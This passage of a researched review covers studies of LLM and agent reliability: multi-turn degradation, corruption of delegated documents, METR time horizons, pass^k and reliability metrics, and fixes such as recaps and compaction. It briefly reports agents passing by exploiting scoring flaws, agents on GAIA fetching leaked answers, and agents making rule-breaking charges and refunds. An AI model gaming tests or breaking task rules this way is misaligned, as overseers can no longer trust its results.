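The models often answered too early. On the programming and mathematics tasks, they scored 31 on average when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they made it in the last fifth. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, since some may both prompt an early answer and be hard to get right.

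The models also built on their earlier wrong answers. Later attempts grew longer, and even the Python programs that worked were 27% longer than working programs written from a complete instruction. This suggests that the models left in code based on earlier assumptions.

The third behaviour was giving too much weight to the first and last messages. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from the second and third. An even spread would be about 12% per turn, so the models mainly favoured the newest documents.

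Finally, the models wrote too much. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% higher than those with the longest. The researchers compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Long replies may contain more guesses, which the model later treats as if the user had supplied them. But a model that has already made mistakes may also write more.

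The performance of the two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, dropped about as much as that of the others, and their replies were about a third longer on average. Warning GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions helped little, raising its average over four tasks from 59 to 60. This experiment did not test whether the model would do better if it actually waited.

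### A retest and a dispute over the cause

Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10–20%. Provenance Brief's 2026 summary of the article, published under the same title, dates it to February 2026 and mentions GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6.

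The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest. The Decoder describes the new drop as relative to the bulleted list, but the 39% drop is relative to the original instruction. Relative to the bulleted list, the earlier drop was about 36%. Queen and Zou also classed the weakness as reduced but still present in their broader retest.

Missing information can explain a wrong answer early in the conversation, but not at the end, when the model has every piece it had in the bulleted list. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes a stronger criticism, that the main problem is a mismatch between what users express and what models take them to mean. The simulated user is "lazy" and lets wrong assumptions pass, so the model drifts further from what the user wanted. In the paper's tests, rewriting the user's input to make the intention clearer recovered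 much of the lost performance.

The critics are right that the simulated user is unusually passive. A person who reads "three hours" might reply that the model has forgotten about the melting, but the simulated user rarely corrected a model in this way. The recovery confirms that models can do the tasks when someone else organises the information, as they did with the bulleted list, but it doesn't settle whether the user or the model is at fault. A competent assistant should do some of that organising itself, or ask. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions.

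The two accounts imply different remedies. If the mismatch is the main cause, developers could put a rewriting step between the user and an existing model. Laban and colleagues found that restating the earlier messages recovered only part of the loss, and they want developers to train models to handle such conversations themselves.

### Earlier answers that contradict an instruction

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (May 2026), Camassa and Shiller wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, as Sinha and colleagues had done with running sums. The user's first message told the model to answer every question in a particular way. The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 turns in which the model appeared to have answered some other way, and asked a new question. In the simplest version, the instruction was to always answer "USA", and every inserted answer was "EU".

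Each of the 13 models eventually followed the inserted pattern in at least some versions of the test, but they differed widely in how often they followed the instruction. When the required answer was a fixed word or phrase, Llama 3.3 70B did so 99% of the time, averaged over all lengths of history, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% for Qwen3 235B. Scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability did not significantly predict these averages.

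The models' average rose from 27% to 43% when the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation into Russian where the inserted answers were in French. Varied answers seem to protect a model, perhaps because they leave no exact text to copy. Having to engage with the question wasn't what helped. In tests on three models, classifying each question as "science" or "humanities" was about as fragile as repeating a fixed word, while writing a few sentences on an unrelated topic was much more robust. Results from one-word tests may exaggerate the problem in ordinary conversations.

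The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its training, as with "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round". When the statements in the instruction and the pattern were swapped, it followed the instruction only 6% of the time. A low score on these versions can therefore reflect a preference for one of the two statements as well as a failure to follow the instruction.

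Thinking raised GPT-5.2's average on the full-response tasks from 57% to 92%, and that of Hermes-4 70B, an open model, from 4% to 60%. In some runs, however, Hermes concluded in its thinking that it should follow the instruction, then gave the other answer. Sinha and colleagues had found that thinking protected Qwen3 models from errors in their history, but in these tests it only reduced the history's influence.

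Asking a model what it is about to do is a poor safeguard. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time.

It isn't always clear that following the pattern is a mistake. A user who asks 50 more questions without objecting to the answers might seem to have accepted them. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same ambiguity. The experimenters told Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to use a new meaning for a word. A single later sentence that used the word differently could reverse the effect. They concluded that the model weighs an instruction against other evidence in the text about what the user means. That is often useful, but the model may stop following an instruction that no one has withdrawn.

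### Edits that a model has to undo

Starting a new session for each request removes the misleading history, but errors can still build up in the document itself. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

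Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and producing one for many fields takes a lot of work. The test avoids this by using edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged list has the same content as the original, so any difference in content is an error the model introduced.

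A separate program for each field measures the difference. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. The main experiment put each document through ten round trips, or 20 edits, with no one checking the results in between. The documents were short, up to about 5,000 tokens, and came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the model didn't need.

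All 19 models damaged the documents. The table shows average scores for five of them, where 100 means no damage. The last column shows the final score each model would have had if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Expected after 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 81 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 73 | 55 |
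| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 72 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91 | 64 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 48 | 41 |

The top three models lost 25 points on average, which the researchers describe as corrupting 25% of the content. The score is weighted by importance, so this doesn't mean a quarter of the lines were wrong. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have shown the large difference between them.

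Damage accumulated more slowly than a constant rate implies, probably in part because some documents are easier to damage than others. This has the same effect on the average as a mix of easy and hard tasks. The edits also repeated, because most documents came with fewer than ten pairs. Losses still continued, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60 after 100 edits.

Most round trips did little harm, but the few that lowered the score by 10 points or more accounted for about 80% of all the damage, a pattern the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its 20-edit runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. A Gemini user would therefore usually get back a document in fairly good condition, but sometimes a badly damaged one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

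Results varied widely by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code with almost no loss. The researchers considered a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scored at least 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that threshold in 11 of the 52 fields, and no other model did better overall. Edits that reorganised a whole document, by splitting, merging or classifying its contents, were harder than local changes to the text.

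A model that did nothing would get a perfect score under this method, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 review a sample of 12,409 edits. It judged that the models had attempted all or part of the task in 94% of them. About 17% were only partial attempts, which are easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high. The method also misses some errors. For example, if a model puts a train ticket in the file for food expenses, merging the files by date will still restore the original accounts. On the other hand, half of the 20 edits only reverse the previous one, and some of the damage may come from reversals that no client would request.

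### Document size, distractors and tools

Longer documents degraded more, and the difference grew with each edit. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, scores for 1,000-token documents fell from 97 after two edits to 91 after 20, while scores for 10,000-token documents fell from 90 to 60. A model without tools has to write out the whole document each time, so a longer document gives it more chances to change something by accident.

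The unneeded files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by less than half a point after two edits but by 6 points after 20, so the files would have looked harmless in a test with a single edit.

The researchers tested four models with tools, and all four did worse than without them, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points. Tools can spare a model from rewriting a whole file, because it can run code or replace a single phrase, but these models still wrote out many files by hand. They also read two to five times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%, so newer models may benefit more from tools. The set-up was basic, with tools for reading files, writing files and running code but no special procedure for checking the result.

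Microsoft, where the researchers work, described the study's limits in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It says the benchmark is a stress test of work with little human checking and does not measure a model's overall ability, its success at tasks or the results users get. Microsoft puts the loss at 19–34% for strong models and below 1% for Python. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, especially where software can compare the new document with the old one, but the note includes no measurements of such systems.

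The models are also improving fast. OpenAI's score rose from 15 with GPT-4o to 72 with GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o. The 25% figure therefore describes the best models of early 2026, working without tools or supervision.

### What simulated users can show

Simulations let researchers repeatedly give a model the same task in two forms and measure the difference in results. This would be slow and expensive with people. Laban and colleagues estimate that their 200,000 simulated conversations cost about $5,000.

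The simulated users mostly behave as intended. When Laban and colleagues checked conversations by hand, they found mistakes that put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a later study with a similar design, checked 2,345 user messages and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey a piece of the task did so.

But the simulated user also adds some unreliability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the split-instruction method to questions that require looking up documents. In 15 conversations about the same question, the user's first message was always identical, but the second appeared in 11 different wordings. When Laban and colleagues set only the simulated user's temperature to zero, GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs fell from 41 points to 36, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 50 to 39. So part of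 the gap that they attribute to the models comes from differences in what the simulated user wrote.

A simulation can't measure how often real conversations fail. Laban and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because real users change their minds, misunderstand terms and leave things out. They cite a study in which people had to convey a complete instruction through a chat and did so only 34% of the time. But real users can also point out a mistake or start again, which would make the figures too high. The experiments don't establish which effect is larger, and they cover only English-language tasks with answers that software can score.

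The same uncertainty applies to delegated editing, where the simulated user never opens the file. A person who compared each version with the previous one might notice a large loss and restore the earlier version, although a changed number is easy to miss. To measure what people would lose, researchers would need to give them the same documents and edits, then record which errors they notice and how long they spend checking.

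## Agent benchmarks of task length and consistency

In the editing tests, the model received an instruction for each change. Agent benchmarks instead give the model a goal, a computer and some tools, let it choose its own steps, and score the result. Some measure how long a task an agent can finish, and others measure how often it finishes the same task over repeated attempts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

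METR's time horizon, the source of the data behind Ord's half-life model, measures the length of task an agent can complete, in human working time. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for attempts of one hour and four hours is two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task, but 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

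Next, METR staff use a small practice set to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and returns their results. The agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring and correct the marks of any they find.

METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the task's length in human time, t:

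ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% success the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

Suppose the fitted β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is two hours. The curve then predicts 77% success on 30-minute tasks, 23% on eight-hour tasks and 8% on 32-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

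### Estimates from 2026

Both the horizons and their margins of error have grown quickly.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

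The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January re-estimate with more tasks. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are probably a little high.

The upper limit of METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower limit, because the benchmark has few tasks hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them.

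Suppose the ten longest tasks in a benchmark each take people 30 hours. If an agent completes six of them, a curve with a β of 0.6 puts its 50% horizon at 48 hours. If it completes eight, the horizon is about 150 hours. Completing two more tasks triples the estimate, and both estimates are longer than any task in the benchmark.

METR began to warn in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

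*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. A working week would be at the top of that range. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way beyond about 30 hours, the upper end of the range METR had tested.

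The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR's method ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount leaves their growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also distort the growth rate.

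The growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. In METR's January data, horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. On the older set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update.

### What a 50% horizon does not promise

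A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had an estimated 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one particular task therefore learns little from the 50% figure. Trying the agent several times on similar work would be more informative.

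The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who already knows the project might do a "two-hour" task much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't amount to a day of that employee's work.

METR also excludes work that is long only because it repeats. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An agent with a time horizon of days could therefore still lose count of a few hundred identical letters.

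The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it assessed the whole result instead of using an automatic score. The measure may not work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant work.

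The November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on work that a program can check, but it might take months to find out whether a research plan is good.

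A 50% success rate is far too low for many uses, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could make the estimate unreliable.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

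Thirteen months earlier, agents were almost useless to clients for this work. GPT-6 Astra can finish some week-long tasks on METR's benchmark, but it still failed almost four in five freelance projects. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks use different tasks and standards. The freelance index counts only finished work of professional quality, whereas METR's scoring program only checks whether the result meets preset criteria.

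Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested AI agents on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

AI companies' internal data also suggest shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so errors in that conversion may account for some of the gap. The rest is consistent with everyday research being much messier than benchmark tasks.

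### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe what happens over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of ten independent runs, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@10) is over 99.9%, while its chance of succeeding every time (pass^10) is about 11%. The same agent can look almost perfect or very unreliable, depending on which measure its developer reports.

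Pass@k suits tasks where a trustworthy checker is easy to run. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker can run an agent ten times and keep a proof that passes. When every run has consequences, as when ten customers ask for the same kind of refund, pass^k is more suitable.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so raising an average success rate to the power k can give a badly wrong result, as the two hypothetical models in the first section show.

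| Hypothetical model | One run | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always fails the same tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B: fails at random | 80% | over 99.9% | 11% |

Results for GPT-4o on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a success rate on the retail tasks of 61% for single runs and 25% for eight successes in a row. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and runs were independent, the rate for eight in a row would be only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some of the tasks, though these two rates don't identify which ones.

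### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k still mixes consistency with accuracy, since an agent that always fails scores zero however consistent it is. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They split their four requirements into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
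| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take them in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats change |
| | Prompt | How much remains when the instruction is reworded |
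| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to the actual outcomes |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

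The researchers tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web browsing or reading files. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The team has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which it maintains. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability did not improve at nearly the same rate. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models have since succeeded these, so the result does not cover the best agents of late 2026.

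Discrimination matters most to a user who wants to know which answers to check. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the wrong answers. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which succeeded 80% of the time, stated confidence that was little more useful for this. In a comparison of one of its successes with one of its failures, its confidence was higher for the success only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

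Agents handled failing tools well, but rewording an instruction still affected some of them considerably. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task. Safety improved, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The second-ranked agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks despite a safety score of 0.97.

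### Problems with the reliability scores

Outside readers found a mistake in the preprint's measure of outcome consistency. The original formula gave a task zero unless every run had the same outcome, so a task with nine successes in ten runs scored the same as one with five. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It gives 1 when every run has the same outcome, 0.64 for nine successes in ten and 0 for an even split.

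The team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers. One file available to the agents contained the correct answer, file names revealed the benchmark, and agents often went straight to websites that had copied the questions and answers. Other faults made some tasks impossible, including every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The team fixed these problems before publishing the final results and says the general trend still holds.

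A harder problem is that the scores depend on accuracy more than the researchers intended. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds only 17% of the time but has the fifth-best outcome consistency, because it fails so regularly. The formula is meant to reward that regularity, but users gain little from it.

The Brier score has the opposite bias for an overconfident agent. If an agent always states 90% confidence, its Brier score rises from 0.32 to 0.83 as its success rate rises from 17% to 80%, even though it is no better at predicting when it will fail. This metric accounts for most of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents on the tracker. Some of the modest gain in reliability may therefore reflect higher accuracy, which would strengthen the researchers' conclusion.

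The two rates of improvement are also hard to compare because the scales differ. The 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability, so even a poor agent has a high reliability score and less room to improve it. The highest-ranked agent is 70% closer to perfect accuracy than the lowest-ranked one and 58% closer to perfect reliability, a much smaller contrast than the raw scores suggest. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence of a plateau because it doesn't depend on comparing the scales.

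Khanal and colleagues object that the work lacks "empirical validation at scale". Fifteen models is a fair number, but two benchmarks is not many, especially since the same agent often scored quite differently on the two.

### Longer tasks in three kinds of work

Khanal and colleagues built a benchmark of 396 tasks to measure how performance changes as tasks get longer, which neither τ-bench nor GAIA shows. The tasks cover programming, web research and document processing, and each field has 33 tasks in each of four bands based on how long the tasks take a person. They ran ten open-weight models on every task three times with a memory aid and three times without, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

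Average success on a single run was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of 5–30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30–120 minutes, and 52% on tasks of two hours or more. The decline varied widely by field. The table shows the average share of each task that the models completed, with parts weighted by importance.

| Field | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
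| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Performance on document processing hardly declined, probably because the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably indicate how many steps an agent must take. A document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, since models read much faster than people. A programming task that takes a person equally long needs 15–25.

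The paper claims that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but the data don't settle the question. Its evidence is that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of those in the third band, where independent errors would predict 33% if the tasks had four times as many steps. But the factor of four is an assumption, and the longer tasks may also have harder steps. DeepSeek V3 did better than the same assumption predicts, succeeding on 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest, compared with a predicted 74%.

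Some rankings changed as tasks got longer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored 75% and 76% on the shortest tasks, but 55% and 34% on the longest. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from eighth place to fifth. The paper's most prominent example, GLM-4.5 Air falling from first to fourth, is weaker evidence because the top four models were within two points of each other on short tasks, and GLM also ranks fourth on those tasks in another set of the paper's figures. The same four models led on both the shortest and longest tasks, so a short test would have identified the strongest group but not the best of the other models.

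The best models' results varied more on long tasks than on short ones, which the paper calls a sign of capability. The increase is less surprising than it looks, because the variance of a single pass-or-fail run is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is highest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94% on the two shorter bands to 83% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by about 2.4, close to the 2.6 the paper reports.

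The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns". DeepSeek V3 had one in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks. The researchers flagged a meltdown when a model's tool calls were too varied over five steps. Their threshold requires at least four different tools in five calls, which could be ordinary work such as listing files, reading one, editing it and running a test. An agent stuck repeating one call would not be flagged. The measure may mostly identify models that use a wide range of tools.

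The memory aid let a model save notes, which then appeared in its instructions at every later step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, it did not clearly help any of the ten models. Kimi K2.5's score for partial completion fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and the Mistral model's from 0.71 to 0.58, though most of the other changes were small. Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading notes used up steps and context. Each run was also limited to 120,000 input tokens, so the growing notes may have ended some runs early. Other kinds of memory might do better than this simple design.

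The paper recommends dividing long tasks into short ones and starting afresh for each, and estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success from 80% to 93%. But 93% is its chance of completing one short piece. If a task had four such pieces, with independent errors and no checking between them, the chance of completing all four would be about 74%, below the 80% without division. Splitting a task would help if the pieces were easier than the benchmark's short tasks, or if something caught a failed piece before the next one began.

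## Trials of ways to prevent or catch errors

Many of the failures described so far have obvious remedies, such as having the user repeat instructions that the model loses track of, or having software shorten a history that gets too long. Researchers have compared several such remedies with doing nothing. Changing only the text in the model's context usually recovers part of the lost performance. Methods that catch errors can recover far more, but they require answers that can be compared or tested by something outside the model.

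### Restating the task

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating an instruction given in pieces. In the "snowball" condition, every user message repeats all the earlier pieces before adding a new one. In the "recap" condition, the conversation proceeds as usual until the user has given every piece. In a final message, the user then tells the model that its answers were wrong, lists all the pieces and asks it to try again. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the six tasks.

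| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 87 | 93 |
| All pieces in one message | 84 | 91 |
| One piece per message | 50 | 59 |
| Snowball | 62 | 65 |
| Recap | 67 | 77 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini. It is less realistic, though, because unlike snowballing it requires whoever sends the last message to know that it is the last and that the earlier answers were wrong. The paper reports that snowballing recovered 15–20% of the loss, which matches the GPT-4o scores, but the GPT-4o-mini scores work out to 31%.

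GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with the single message, even though the recap contains the same list of pieces and gives the model an extra attempt. The main difference is that the failed conversation was still in the context during the recap. This supports the researchers' advice that users ask the model to summarize everything they have requested, then paste the summary into a new conversation. But the researchers did not test summaries written by a model. The score of 91 comes from lists that people had checked for completeness, so a summary that left something out would do worse.

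### Reciting the evidence first

A similar fresh start can help with long documents. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant evidence from a long input, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only the question and that evidence. The table shows how often Mistral, the smaller of their two open models, solved school mathematics problems padded with essays.

| Tokens of filler | Answering directly | Reciting first |
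|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 76% |
| 3,750 | 49% | 71% |
| 7,500 | 43% | 67% |
| 15,000 | 42% | 69% |
| 26,250 | 36% | 67% |

With the most filler, reciting first nearly doubled Mistral's accuracy. With no filler, it still raised accuracy by 5.6 points, which suggests that a small part of the benefit does not depend on length.

GPT-4o had less room to improve. On two sets of document questions from RULER, a standard long-text benchmark, reciting first raised its score by 2 to 4 points on the harder set and by at most 2.6 points on the easier one.

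The method fails when the model overlooks a piece of evidence, because the second prompt gives it no chance to find what it missed. The researchers left the small open models out of the RULER test because these models failed to find the evidence, which made them less accurate than if they had answered directly.

### Condensing a long history

An agent that works for hours can fill its context window. Just before that happens, most agent software prompts the model to summarise its work, deletes the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

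Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested how well an agent could continue a task from a summary of its earlier work. They used 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through and had one of 12 models summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The same agent then resumed from the summary. It completed 57% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models.

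These figures probably overstate the damage. An agent that has solved a task three times can still fail the fourth time with its history intact. Each continuation also had only as many actions as the original run had left, so taking a slightly longer route counted as failure. Cutting a history to a tenth of its length is also drastic when the history is short. At the earliest stopping point, the coding runs had produced only about 2,300 tokens, which left roughly 230 for the summary.

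The results also depended heavily on where the agent kept its progress.

| Point at which the history was cut | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 53% | 64% | 67% |
| Halfway | 43% | 73% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way | 35% | 86% | 72% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so cutting the history later risks losing more of them. A coding agent's edits remain in its files, and even without a summary it could often work out from those files what to do next. A summary written a quarter of the way through did not help.

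Chen and colleagues compared the summaries from failed runs with the histories they replaced. When a summary omitted something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. Other summaries presented a guess as fact. This fault appeared in 57% of the runs that ended early with a failure and 46% of those that ran out of actions.

Agents can keep working through many compactions when their progress is saved in files. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents on jobs such as reproducing the code for a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse on the research papers when compaction began early, scoring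 0.38 out of 1 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

None of the alternatives they tried beat an ordinary summary. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult barely changed the two newer models' scores on the research papers and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's to about 0.24. (The note-taking aid in Khanal and colleagues' benchmark did not clearly help either.) Having a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but hardly affected Opus 4.6's. The researchers ran each set-up only twice on each of three papers, so small differences mean little.

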